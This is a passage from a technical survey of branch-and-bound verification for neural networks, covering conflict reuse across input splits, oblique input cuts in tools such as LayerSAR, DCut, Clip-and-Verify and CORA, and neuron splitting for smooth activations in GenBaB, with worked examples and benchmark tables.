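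A conflict on a box also holds on every smaller box inside it. Any counterexample in the smaller box with the conflict's ReLU states would also lie in the larger box, where the network and the property are the same, so the conflict would have been false there too. Elsaleh and colleagues prove this for any refinement of a problem, meaning that the network stays the same while the input region, the set of forbidden outputs or both get smaller.

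A verifier can reuse a box's conflicts in the smaller boxes inside it, but not in the larger box that contains it or in neighbouring boxes. For example, in the strip of the two-ReLU network where x1 runs from 1/2 to 1, the neurons cannot both be inactive. If m = −0.1, the property f > 0 is false at the point (−1, 0), where both neurons are inactive. A verifier that applied the strip's conflict to the whole box would discard the states that contain this counterexample.

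The verifier keeps the conflicts in a SAT solver, a program that checks whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a set of logical conditions. After bounding a subproblem as usual, the verifier gives the SAT solver the neuron states fixed so far. If these states contradict the conflicts, the verifier discards the subproblem. If they force the state of another neuron, the verifier adds that state as a constraint.

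The two-ReLU network with m = 0.1 shows how much this can save. Suppose the inner solver computes the pre-activation ranges once for each box, as many verifiers do. On the full box, it splits the first neuron, takes the inactive case and proves both states of the second neuron there. This gives two conflicts:

- z1 inactive and z2 inactive
- z1 inactive and z2 active

Now suppose time runs out and the outer loop cuts x1 at zero. Without the inherited conflicts, each half needs a full search of seven bound computations, for a total of 14. With them, the verifier still bounds the case where z1 is inactive in each half and fails to prove it, but the SAT solver then rules out both states of z2. This saves two computations per half, so the total falls to ten. Inheriting the conflicts reduces the work added by the cut, but finishing the original search would have taken only three more computations.

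Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method in Marabou on Lyapunov certificates for a spacecraft docking system with four state variables. Training alternated between adjusting a neural certificate and verifying its conditions, which produced 680 verification problems. The program first tried each problem for up to five seconds. After a timeout, it split the widest input range in half and raised the time limit by 50%. It solved 189 problems without splitting, so inheritance could affect only the other 491.

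| Method | Mean time | Solved within 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Without inheritance | 84.1 s | 489 of 491 |
| With inheritance | 43.9 s | 491 of 491 |

The two timeouts can account for at most five of the 40 seconds saved on average. The verifier used the conflicts surprisingly rarely. On average, it recorded 7.9, and the inherited ones discarded a subproblem or fixed a neuron only 1.7 times. A conflict that applies near the top of a search can remove a large subtree, which may explain how so few uses saved so much time. The implementation can also keep the network encoded between related problems. If only the version with inheritance did so, part of the time saved came from that rather than from the conflicts.

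Nested boxes also arise when a verifier looks for the largest perturbation that a classifier tolerates. Conflicts found for a large perturbation remain valid for smaller ones. On a digit classifier, reusing them reduced the mean time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images solved from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

These conflicts are often longer than necessary because they contain every neuron state fixed on the way to the subproblem. Shorter conflicts rule out more combinations of states, with a two-state conflict excluding a quarter of them and a five-state conflict only a thirty-second. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, shorten conflicts by fixing each unstable neuron in each state in turn and recording which other neurons this forces. They can then remove any state in a conflict that follows from the others. In the example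 above, the two conflicts would reduce to the single statement that z1 cannot be inactive, and each half would need three bound computations instead of five. Davis and Wu report up to 34% more proofs in Marabou and α,β-CROWN, though they use the method within one neuron search rather than across input cuts.

Conflicts are no longer valid if the network itself changes, for example when its developers round its weights to save memory. Ugare and colleagues' program, IVAN, reuses the tree of splits instead. It starts from the splits that worked on the old network and computes new bounds for every part. With input splits on ACAS Xu, this was 3.8 times as fast on average as starting from scratch.

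### When an early cut pays

An outer cut reduces total work if the inner solver takes less time on both halves combined than on the whole box. Wu and colleagues found that many cuts do not reduce it, because one or both halves take about as long as the whole box.

A simple model shows how much a cut has to achieve. Suppose the solver's time doubles with every g additional unstable neurons, and a cut stabilises s neurons in each half of a box with U unstable ones. The cut then pays if

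2 · 2^((U − s)/g) < 2^(U/g), which means s > g.

In the worst case g is 1, but real searches grow more slowly. Katz and colleagues often observed that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network made the rest stable, which suggests a g of around 10. An input cut would then have to stabilise more than ten ReLUs in each half. This is plausible when five inputs feed 300 neurons, but much less plausible when the cut halves the range of one pixel out of 784.

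This requirement is lower when processors are idle. With two processors, the verifier finishes sooner if each half takes even slightly less time than the whole box, although the total computation may increase. This advantage disappears once there are more boxes than processors.

When to divide the input also matters, because a solver that is close to finishing should continue, as in the example where three more bounds would have been enough. Kouvaros and Lomuscio varied how long Venus2 works on the whole problem before dividing it, and intermediate values gave the best results. Dividing too early added work to easy problems, and waiting too long delayed the divisions that hard problems needed.

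## Cutting the input region along neuron boundaries

The input cuts in Venus and Marabou run parallel to the axes. A verifier can also cut the input region along the surface where a neuron switches between active and inactive. For a first-layer ReLU, this cut is the same as a neuron split. In later layers, the surface can bend, and the verifier can only enclose it between flat cuts.

### Where the neurons switch

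A first-layer neuron with pre-activation z = w·x + b switches between active and inactive at the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. This boundary is parallel to a side of the input box only if the neuron depends on a single input, so most cuts along these boundaries are oblique.

In the two-ReLU network f(x) = 1 + m + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the first neuron switches between active and inactive along the diagonal from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), and the second along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The diagonals cut the input square into four triangles that meet at the centre, one for each leaf of the neuron-split proof. In the right-hand triangle both neurons are active and f = 1 + m − x1, which falls from 1 + m at the centre to m along the edge x1 = 1.

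The second-layer neuron from earlier, v = 3/2 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), has a bent boundary. It follows the line x1 = 3/4 where x2 is between −3/4 and 3/4, then bends at the diagonals and runs to (1/2, 1) and (1/2, −1). No single line matches this boundary, but linear bounds give a line on either side of it. On the full box, the upper lines of the two ReLUs give v ≥ −1/2 − x1, and lower lines of slope 1 give v ≤ 3/2 − 2x1. The neuron is therefore certainly active where x1 ≤ −1/2 and certainly inactive where x1 ≥ 3/4. The bounds do not determine its state in the strip between, which covers 62.5% of the box.

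Neurify and Clip-and-Verify let the two parts of the split overlap in this strip. LayerSAR instead postpones the split until the strip has disappeared, and DCut turns the strip into a third subproblem.

### LayerSAR: one layer at a time

*Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents LayerSAR, which splits only neurons in the earliest layer that still has an unstable neuron. All neurons before that layer are stable, so the layer's pre-activations are exact linear functions of the inputs. In the example, LayerSAR would cut along the diagonals before splitting v. In the right-hand triangle, v is then exactly 3/2 − 2x1, so the next cut there is the line x1 = 3/4.

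Each subproblem has a box, which allows fast bounds, and a list of linear constraints on the inputs. LayerSAR processes it as follows:

1. Compute linear bounds for every neuron over the box.
2. Use a linear program to look for an input that satisfies the constraints and violates the property according to the bounds. If there is none, discard the subproblem.
3. Run the real network on the input found. If it is not a counterexample, add the condition that the bounds permit a violation, which removes inputs already proved safe.
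4. In the earliest layer with unstable neurons, choose the one with the widest pre-activation range. Create one part with z ≤ 0 and one with z > 0.
5. In each part, solve two linear programs per input to find its smallest and largest permitted values, and shrink the box to fit. Test the midpoint and some corners of the new box on the real network.

Every split fixes at least one more neuron in each part, so no branch needs more splits than there were unstable neurons after the first bounding pass. Yin and colleagues show that this can fail when the neurons are split in another order, using a network with one input x between −1 and 1. The first neuron computes ReLU(x), and the second has the pre-activation 4·ReLU(x) − 1, with the linear upper bound 2x + 1. Splitting the second neuron first puts a cut at x = −1/2, although the neuron switches at x = 1/4. Splitting the first neuron next adds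 a cut at x = 0, but the second neuron is still unstable between 0 and 1. If the cut at 0 comes first, the second pre-activation is exactly 4x − 1 for x > 0, and the next cut is at 1/4.

This failure affects only verifiers that encode a split solely as a constraint on the inputs. When the parts overlap, the verifier can fix a neuron in any layer as active in one part and inactive in the other.

On 180 ACAS Xu problems, LayerSAR found 135 proofs and 45 counterexamples in 188 seconds. nnenum and Venus2 also solved all 180, in 400 and 527 seconds. Neurify took 21,443 seconds, but five timeouts of 3,600 seconds each account for most of that. LayerSAR's advantage was largest on the 45 false properties, where it took 19 seconds in total and Neurify took 12,540.

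Yin and colleagues also changed one part of LayerSAR at a time, without a time limit.

| Version | Total time | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| LayerSAR | 188 s | 0 |
| Random neuron from any layer | 73,241 s | 17 |
| Neuron with the highest gradient score | 7,066 s | 21 |
| Neuron with the most dependent neurons, from a later layer | 4,978 s | 20 |
| Box shrunk along the first input only | 436,330 s | 0 |

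The three alternative rules could split each neuron only once, which caused the unsolved cases. The rules also ran inside a program that turns splits into input constraints, which puts splits in later layers at a disadvantage. Oblique cuts did little to improve LayerSAR's bounds unless they also shrank the input box. When LayerSAR updated the range of only one input (last row), iterations rose from 1.2 million to 1.5 billion. Without any shrinking, it failed on most of the problems.

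Shrinking the box takes ten linear programs for an ACAS Xu network, but would take 1,568 for a digit image with 784 pixels. Yin and colleagues also tested LayerSAR on digit classifiers, and it completed far fewer proofs as the permitted change per pixel grew. They attribute this partly to its bounds, which are looser than those of nnenum and Venus2. For larger changes, LayerSAR found counterexamples more efficiently than either tool.

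### DCut: rotating the coordinates

An oblique cut leaves a region that is no longer a box, but fast bounding methods are designed for boxes. DCut, the verifier in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026), solves this by changing the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut. The cut then runs parallel to a side of the box in the new coordinates. Because this change is linear, DCut can add it to the network as an extra first layer and use existing bounding code.

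Their example is the network x + ReLU(y − x) on the unit square. It outputs the larger of x and y, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. The margin is zero, so bisection never finishes: after n cuts of x, the upper bound next to the edge x = 1 is still 1 + 1/(2^n + 1) if y is uncut. DCut cuts along the line y = x instead and uses the coordinates

p = (y − x)/√2 and q = (x + y)/√2.

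In the half where the neuron is active, p runs from 0 to about 0.71 and q from 0 to about 1.41. The output is (p + q)/√2, which reaches 1.5 on this rotated box. This bound is still too high because the box contains points outside the original square. DCut therefore records that the neuron is active and runs a second pass in the original coordinates. The output is now x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1. The other half works the same way.

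The two-ReLU network also needs the second pass. Where both neurons are active, f = 1 + m − (z1 + z2)/2, and a rotated box with z1 and z2 between 0 and 2 gives a lower bound of only m − 1. In the original coordinates, with both states recorded, f = 1 + m − x1 and the lower bound is m. The recorded states complete the proof in both examples, but the rotated box can help in other networks, for instance by stabilising neurons whose boundaries are nearly parallel to the cut.

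For a neuron in a later layer, DCut creates up to three subproblems: one where the neuron's lower bound is at least zero, one where its upper bound is at most zero, and one for the strip between them. The neuron can stay unstable in the strip, so DCut does not guarantee that the search finishes.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu. DCut analysed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of the cases. In one case from the first property, DCut proved 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal proved 621,592. In one case from the third property, DCut proved 64 and ReluVal proved 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the cases. It solves linear programs to find the limits of each new box, and it bounds each subproblem in two coordinate systems.

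The oblique cuts account for only part of the savings in subproblems. DCut also uses Neurify's linear relaxation, which ReluVal lacks, and keeps bounds from earlier passes. Hjort and Rezine did not test bisection with these two features. The results also varied by property, with DCut reaching its proofs at a lower average depth in 87% of cases for the third property but only 23% for the first.

### Clip-and-Verify: using the constraint directly

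Zhou and colleagues avoid linear programming solvers. Relaxed clipping, described earlier, shrinks the box with a closed formula. Complete clipping keeps the half-space and computes bounds on individual neurons subject to it. To minimise a·x + c over a box subject to g·x + h ≤ 0, it maximises

D(β) = c + βh + min (a + βg)·x

over β ≥ 0, where the minimum runs over the box. The multiplier β has the same role as in β-CROWN. D consists of straight pieces, and its slope can change only at the values β = −a_j/g_j, where the coefficient of one input becomes zero. The method sorts these values and finds the one at which D stops rising. For a single constraint, the result is exact.

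A small network from the paper shows how the two methods differ. Its inputs are x1 from −1 to 2 and x2 from −2 to 1, and it computes f = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) with

z1 = x1 − 7x2 + 6 and z2 = 5x1 − x2 − 7.

The aim is to prove f ≥ 0 where the first neuron is inactive, since the property is false on the whole box (f = −1 at (2, 1)). The condition z1 ≤ 0 leaves a triangle with corners (−1, 5/7), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Relaxed clipping encloses this triangle in the box with x1 from −1 to 1 and x2 from 5/7 to 1, which has twice the triangle's area. On this smaller box, the upper bound on z2 falls from 5 to −2.71, so the second neuron is inactive. However, z1 can still reach 2.

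For complete clipping, the upper limit of z2 is the smallest value over β ≥ 0 of

max [(5 − β)x1 + (7β − 1)x2 − 7 − 6β],

where the maximum runs over the original box. The slope changes at β = 1/7 and β = 5. The expression equals 5 at β = 0, about 1.86 at β = 1/7 and −3 at β = 5, after which it rises again. The exact limit is therefore −3. The same method gives an upper limit of 0 for z1, so both neurons are inactive and f = 0.

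Zhou and colleagues get a bound of only −2 from the smaller box because they use a lower line of slope 1 for the first neuron. With slope 0, the bound would be 0 and relaxed clipping would also prove the property. The example therefore overstates the practical difference, but it correctly shows which inputs the box adds.

With several constraints, complete clipping adjusts one multiplier at a time, and the result may no longer be optimal. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

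In input splitting, the constraint comes from the linear lower bound on f. Zhou and colleagues found that it helps to split the box first and then clip each half with the constraint inherited from the parent box. Every version in the table proved 40 properties on the benchmark with Lyapunov functions and 194 on the benchmark with networks for computer systems.

| Method | Lyapunov: subproblems | Lyapunov: time | Computer systems: subproblems | Computer systems: time |
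|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| Relaxed | 92.4 million | 99 s | 2.7 million | 1,194 s |
| Relaxed, after the split | 66.4 million | 98 s | 2.3 million | 1,166 s |
| Complete | 5.3 million | 84 s | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on the first benchmark but saved only 27% of the time. On the second, it removed few subproblems that relaxed clipping had not already removed, and the total time more than doubled. It helped more on very hard problems. For a stability proof of a simulated quadrotor drone, the verifier without clipping timed out after three days. Relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

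In neuron splitting, each split on a branch adds a constraint, so the constraints accumulate with depth. Bounding every hidden neuron under all of them would take too long in a large network. Clip-and-Verify therefore applies complete clipping only to the neurons with the highest BaBSR scores. The bounds on the other neurons tighten only because the input box is smaller.

### CORA: working back from the unsafe outputs

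Koller and colleagues obtain a similar constraint from CORA's zonotopes. An output zonotope has the form

y = c + G_in β_in + G_err β_err,

where β_in contains one coordinate between −1 and 1 for each input and β_err one for each relaxation error. (These are coordinates, not multipliers.) The input box and the output zonotope share the coordinates β_in, so a condition on the output also restricts the inputs. If the unsafe outputs are those with Ay ≤ b, then every unsafe input satisfies

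A G_in β_in ≤ b − Ac − A G_err β_err.

The errors are unknown, so CORA replaces the last term with its largest possible value. This gives Cβ_in ≤ d with

C = A G_in and d = b − Ac + |A G_err|·1,

where the last term adds up the absolute values in each row. CORA can discard all inputs that break this condition, because it has proved them safe.

In the two-ReLU network with m = 0.6 and x1 between 0 and 1, x1 = (1 + β1)/2. CORA's enclosure is f = 0.767 − β1/6, with an error of up to 2/3 in either direction. An output f ≤ 0 therefore requires −β1/6 ≤ −0.1, which means β1 ≥ 0.6 and x1 ≥ 0.8, the same strip that clipping left. CORA then encloses the output again for this strip alone. The new enclosure shows that f is positive throughout the strip, so this half needs no further work. In the experiments, CORA applied up to eight such rounds after each split.

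Koller and colleagues ran CORA with and without this refinement. The table shows means over only the problems that both versions solved, with an arrow from the result without refinement to the result with it.

| Benchmark | Mean subproblems | Mean time | Proofs + counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks | 117.6 → 110.8 | 18.7 → 36.1 s | 15 + 17, unchanged |
| Aircraft taxiing | 38.0 → 31.5 | 0.4 → 0.7 s | 59 + 1, unchanged |
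| ACAS Xu | 1,611.2 → 651.5 | 0.7 → 0.8 s | 138 + 47, unchanged |
| Sentence classification | 4,401.8 → 1,529.2 | 1.6 → 0.3 s | 298 + 575 → 311 + 652 |
| Component lifetime | 3.5 → 1.5 | 8.6 → 0.1 s | 30 + 32, unchanged |
| Distribution shift | 64.8 → 6.4 | 0.6 → 0.2 s | 63 + 8, unchanged |
| MetaRoom | 18.8 → 18.5 | 7.6 → 1.1 s | 90 + 3 → 90 + 7 |
| Image classifiers | 3.5 → 1.0 | 4.9 → 0.1 s | 18 + 54 → 18 + 128 |

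The refinement removed 59.6% of the subproblems on ACAS Xu and 65.3% on the sentence classifiers, but mean times rose on the three benchmarks with two to five inputs. Plain splitting was already fast on ACAS Xu and the taxiing networks, and on the lattice networks the refinement removed too few subproblems to make up for its running time. However, the time for the hardest ACAS Xu problem fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds.

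Of the additional answers, 155 were counterexamples and 13 were proofs. When a box contains fewer safe inputs, the test points are closer to any violation, which may also explain why LayerSAR is fast on false properties.

### What the enclosing box loses

CORA can express a neuron split as another linear constraint on the coordinates. In the two-ReLU network, z1 ≤ 0 becomes β1 + β2 ≤ 0. For a neuron in a later layer, the constraint also involves the coordinates of earlier relaxation errors. To save memory, however, CORA's queue stores only the limits of each constrained set, so the next bounding pass starts from a box.

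This can undo a neuron split completely. Suppose the split requires g·x + h ≤ 0 in one part and g·x + h ≥ 0 in the other. Let v be the value of g·x + h at the centre of the box, and let r_i = |g_i|Δ_i/2, where Δ_i is the width of input i. The range of an input shrinks only if the constraint excludes an entire face of the box. In the first part, this happens for input i when

v + r_i > Σ r_j,

where the sum runs over all the other inputs. In the second part, v changes sign. Both parts get smaller boxes only if some input satisfies

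r_i > |v| + Σ r_j.

Both parts can therefore have smaller boxes than the parent only if one input outweighs all the others combined. The neuron's boundary then separates two opposite faces of the parent's box, much as an ordinary input cut does. If only one part's box shrinks, the other part keeps the parent's box, and a proof for that box would also cover the smaller one. A verifier that keeps only the boxes then gains nothing from the split.

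In the two-ReLU network, v = 0 and r_1 = r_2 = 1, so after splitting the first neuron, the box around each half is still the whole square, even though each half is a triangle with half the area. If x1 is first cut at zero, then where x1 is positive, the box for z1 ≤ 0 shrinks, but the box for z1 ≥ 0 keeps the full range of x2 and contains the smaller box. The condition is even harder to meet with many inputs. If a neuron depends equally on 100 pixels, all the r_i are equal, and no split of that neuron can shrink both boxes.

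CORA avoids some of this loss because it can combine the neuron constraint with the unsafe-output constraint before computing the box. Its competition version also cuts an input in the same step, so the boxes shrink even if the neuron split doesn't shrink them. LayerSAR and α,β-CROWN lose less because they use the neuron's state and constraint as well as the smaller box.

Koller and colleagues tested a related approximation. Finding the smallest enclosing box exactly requires linear programs, so CORA uses a faster formula that may give a slightly larger box. On 45 ACAS Xu problems, exact boxes reduced the mean number of subproblems only from 277.6 to 277.0 but raised the mean time from 1.0 to 823.3 seconds. The fast formula is therefore good enough for computing boxes. However, both versions discarded the half-spaces, so the experiment does not measure how much keeping them would help.

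## Networks with smooth activations

Many networks use curved activation functions, whereas a ReLU is straight on each side of zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. GeLU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, so its graph looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner.

None of these functions is linear on any interval, so a neuron's relaxation still has some error after the verifier narrows its pre-activation range. Therefore, no finite set of neuron splits makes the network linear, and the limit of 2^N leaves no longer applies. Neuron splits can still tighten the bounds, but the verifier has to decide where to cut and may have to cut the same neuron many times.

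Input splitting works as before, except that different lines replace the activation function. Where the function curves downwards, the chord (the straight line between the end points of the graph) lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where the function curves upwards, the reverse is true. Li and colleagues use these lines for the sine function, with tangents both above and below the function if the interval contains an inflection point.

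### How fast the error shrinks

For a smooth function g on an interval from l to u, the distance between the curve and its chord at z is

|g″(t)| (z − l)(u − z)/2

for some t in the interval, where g″ is the second derivative. The product (z − l)(u − z) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals w²/4 for an interval of width w. If M is the largest size of g″, the error of the chord is therefore at most

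Mw²/8.

The largest absolute value of the activation's second derivative, M, is about 0.10 for the sigmoid, 0.77 for tanh, 0.80 for GeLU and 1 for the sine. Over an input interval of width w, the curve is at most Mw²/8 from its chord. The tangent at the point farthest from the chord is parallel to it, so where the curve bends in only one direction, the two lines are also at most Mw²/8 apart.

For a ReLU whose input interval has width w and is centred on zero, the largest error, −lu/(u − l), equals w/4. At w = 0.1, this error is 0.025, while the upper limit on the error for tanh is about 0.001. Halving the interval's width halves the ReLU's largest error if the interval is still centred on zero, but divides the limit for a smooth function by four.

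On the interval from −2 to 2, tanh(z) rises from −0.964 to 0.964. It is convex for negative z and concave for positive z. The best upper line passes through the left endpoint of the curve and is tangent to it at z ≈ 0.77, which gives 0.582z + 0.199. By symmetry, the best lower line is 0.582z − 0.199. The vertical distance between the lines is 0.398, which is also the largest vertical distance between each line and the curve.

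After a cut at zero, the lower line on the right half is the chord 0.482z, and the upper line is the parallel tangent 0.482z + 0.283. The left half is its mirror image. The cut reduces the gap by only 29%, whereas it would reduce the error of a ReLU from 1 to 0, but further cuts are more effective.

| Interval | Gap between the lines for tanh |
|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0.398 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.283 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.082 |
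| 1 to 2 | 0.043 |

The faster rate carries over to whole networks if the verifier uses such lines and recomputes the pre-activation ranges on every box. On small boxes of width w, the error in the bound on f is then at most C′w² for some constant C′, whereas the corresponding limit for ReLU networks was Cw. Cutting each of d inputs until C′w² falls below the margin m produces at most

(2W√(C′/m))^d

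boxes, where W is the starting width of each input. With five inputs, halving the margin multiplies this limit by about 5.7, compared with 32 for ReLU networks. Interval arithmetic does not benefit in this way, because its error is generally still proportional to w.

### Cutting a neuron's interval at a chosen point

A verifier can also split a smooth neuron by cutting the interval [l, u] of its pre-activation z at a point p, so that z lies between l and p in one subproblem and between p and u in the other. VeriNet (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) already used branch-and-bound on sigmoid and tanh networks, with a commercial linear programming solver. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to almost any nonlinear function. Its method, GenBaB, is now part of α,β-CROWN, and Ladner and colleagues list it among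 the techniques of the version that won the 2026 competition.

The midpoint can be a poor place to cut. For example, tanh on the interval from 0 to 5 has nearly all its curvature at the left end. The table shows the area between the chord and the tangent at the middle of each part, the tangent that minimizes this area.

| Cut | Area between the lines |
|---|---|
| none | 2.43 |
| at the midpoint, 2.5 | 0.90 |
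| at 1.4 | 0.42 |

GenBaB uses this area to choose its cutting points. Before the search, it goes through pairs of limits l and u between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, finds the cut with the smallest total area for each pair, and stores the results in a table. During the search, it looks up the nearest pair and uses the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. Building the table took 49 to 112 seconds for networks with a single type of smooth activation. A verifier needs to do this only once per network, however many properties it checks.

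The same procedure works for functions of two variables, such as the products in an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences. For a product xy, the plane l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y is a valid lower bound, and its error is (x − l_x)(y − l_y). The largest error is the product of the widths of the two ranges, so halving either range halves it. GenBaB uses a coarser table for two-variable functions, with steps of 0.1. This table still takes up 800 megabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for a function of one variable.

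In an LSTM, one number can be an input to several nonlinear functions, such as a multiplication and a tanh. GenBaB therefore splits the number's range, which narrows the relaxation of every function that uses it. To choose where to split, it adds up the areas for all these functions. An early version, *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2023), allowed any number of parts per split, while the later version always creates two.

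### Choosing the neuron and keeping the constraint

GenBaB ranks neurons by an estimate of the lower bound on f after the split. Unlike BaBSR's score, this estimate includes the split's effect on earlier layers, but it does not need a full backward pass for every candidate:

1. During the first bounding pass, save a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on each neuron's pre-activation in terms of the network's inputs.
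2. For each part of a possible cut, compute new lines for the functions that directly use the neuron. Reuse the stored coefficients from the layers after them.
3. This gives a lower bound on f that depends on the neuron's pre-activation. Replace the pre-activation with the saved linear bounds, which skips all the layers in between.
4. Take the value at the worst corner of the input box as the estimate.

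The saved bounds come from the original problem, so they may be looser than bounds computed for the current subproblem. They are good enough for ranking, and GenBaB computes a proper bound after splitting.

It keeps the new condition on the neuron with the same kind of multiplier as β-CROWN. In the part with z ≥ p, for any β ≥ 0,

f(x) ≥ a·x + c − β(z − p),

where a·x + c is the lower bound from the backward pass. For example, let f(x) = tanh(x) with x between −2 and 2, and suppose a split requires x ≥ 0. The lower line is then 0.482x, but its minimum over the whole box is −0.964. With β = 0.482 the bound becomes 0, the exact minimum for this subproblem.

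When GenBaB splits a neuron, it keeps the pre-activation ranges of all other neurons from the first pass, as other current verifiers do. A smooth neuron therefore gets better lines only when the verifier splits that neuron.

### Results by activation function

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB mainly on robustness problems for image classifiers. They removed the problems that a simple bounding pass could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample. The table shows how many problems they proved as they added one technique at a time. It combines results for 12 fully connected photograph classifiers, with 100 problems per network and a limit of 300 seconds per problem. The version with simple splits uses a generalised form of BaBSR and always cuts at the midpoint.

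| Activation | Problems | No splits | Simple splits | With the new ranking | With chosen cutting points too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 400 | 126 | 138 | 193 | 196 |
| Tanh | 200 | 31 | 42 | 58 | 59 |
| Sine | 300 | 10 | 24 | 111 | 117 |
| GeLU | 300 | 104 | 157 | 169 | 186 |

The choice of neuron mattered much more than the cutting point for every activation except GeLU. On the sigmoid and tanh networks, the optimised points added only four proofs in total, which suggests that few of their intervals were as lopsided as the one from 0 to 5. The sine networks gained most from splitting, probably because two straight lines fit a curve with several bends poorly. The benefit still declined with network size. On four-layer sine networks, GenBaB proved 60 properties with 100 neurons per layer and 22 with 500.

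Splitting helped less on older digit classifiers trained by other groups. The next table covers the first 100 test images for each network. The last column gives the number of images on which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier can verify more images than that.

| Network | VeriNet | α,β-CROWN, no splits | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 100 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
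| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 200 | 81 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 layers of 100 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 31 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 200 | 30 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh, 9 layers of 100 | 16 | 58 | 59 | 96 |

VeriNet splits neurons, yet on the tanh networks it proved fewer than half as many properties as α,β-CROWN did without any splits, so good bounds helped more than splitting there. Shi and colleagues suspect that on two of the networks the initial bounds were too loose for splitting to help, possibly because the networks had not been trained to be robust. An extension of Marabou had reportedly proved 96 properties on the nine-layer sigmoid network, but the attack found counterexamples for eight of the 100 images, so at least four of those proofs must be wrong.

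GenBaB's largest gains came on vision transformers, which combine ReLUs with products, divisions and exponentials. On four such networks, α,β-CROWN proved 22 of at most 300 properties without splits, and GenBaB proved 242. Splitting only the ReLUs already gave 235 proofs, so splitting the smooth functions as well added just seven. ReLU splits also produced most of the gain on a benchmark from electricity planning, where a network proposes an operating plan for power plants and the verifier checks it against physical constraints. The number of proofs rose from 16 without splits to 21 with ReLU splits alone and to 22, the maximum, with all splits. On three LSTMs, which have no ReLUs, splitting raised the total only from 107 to 118.

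Shi and colleagues did not compare GenBaB with input splitting. Most of their problems have 784 or 3,072 varying inputs, and bisecting the inputs would probably have done badly on those. Their results therefore do not show which kind of split is better for a smooth network with few inputs.

### Positive and zero margins

When the margin m is positive, input splitting is guaranteed to finish if every side of the input box keeps shrinking. Neuron splitting is guaranteed to finish if every neuron's interval keeps shrinking and the bounding method uses the split constraints. In both cases, the relaxed network approaches the real one until its minimum differs from the true minimum by less than m.

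GenBaB's ranking could keep splitting some neurons and leave others with wide intervals. Limiting the number of input splits on a branch, which is enough for ReLU networks, does not prevent this, because with smooth activations a branch can contain infinitely many neuron splits. A simple remedy is to halve the widest input range at every tenth split.

At zero margin there is no general guarantee, even for neuron splitting. Replace the ReLUs in the small network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with tanh, so that

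f(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x)

on the interval from −2 to 2. The output is always zero, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. After any finite number of splits, at least one subproblem still contains a whole interval of inputs. Tanh is not linear there, so its lower and upper lines are a positive distance apart somewhere in that interval, and the bound on f is negative. No number of input splits or neuron splits can prove the property with these relaxations, whereas a single cut at zero proves it for the ReLU version.

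If the network also adds a constant m, 16 equal intervals are enough for m = 0.01 and 128 for m = 0.0001. Some properties with zero margin are still easy to prove. For example, tanh(x) ≥ 0 on [0, 2] follows from the chord 0.482x. Li and colleagues write that splitting activations can make verification complete without input splits, but for smooth functions this holds only when the margin is positive.

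### Lyapunov functions and other control problems

Zero margins arise naturally in control. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the state where a system should settle, called the equilibrium, and positive everywhere else. To show that the system is stable, the verifier has to prove that V falls at every step, or that

f(x) = V(x) − V(g(x)) > 0,

where g(x) is the state that follows x. This f can contain a neural controller, a second network that computes V, and a model of the physical system with sines and products. It is exactly zero at the equilibrium, so bisection would never finish around that point.

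Li and colleagues describe two ways around the problem. The first is to allow a small tolerance. One of their examples has two state variables between −2 and 2, and the verifier has to prove

V(g(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001.

As long as the state remains in the box, repeated steps bring V down to about 0.00001. The proof thus shows that the system gets very close to the equilibrium, but not that it converges. The second method, for continuous-time systems, leaves out a small region around the equilibrium. The verifier proves that the system enters this region in finite time and stays there.

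The quadratic error rate helps near the equilibrium. If f grows at least in proportion to r² at distance r from the equilibrium, the width of a box can grow in proportion to r, because the error is at most C′w². The ring of states between distances r and 2r then needs about the same number of boxes for any small r, so halving the radius of the excluded region adds only one more ring. If the error were proportional to w, the boxes would have to shrink in proportion to r², and each ring closer to the equilibrium would need more boxes.

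For these problems, Li and colleagues' main algorithm splits the inputs. It usually uses the coefficients of the linear lower bound to choose which input to split, though this rule is not always better than splitting the input with the widest range.

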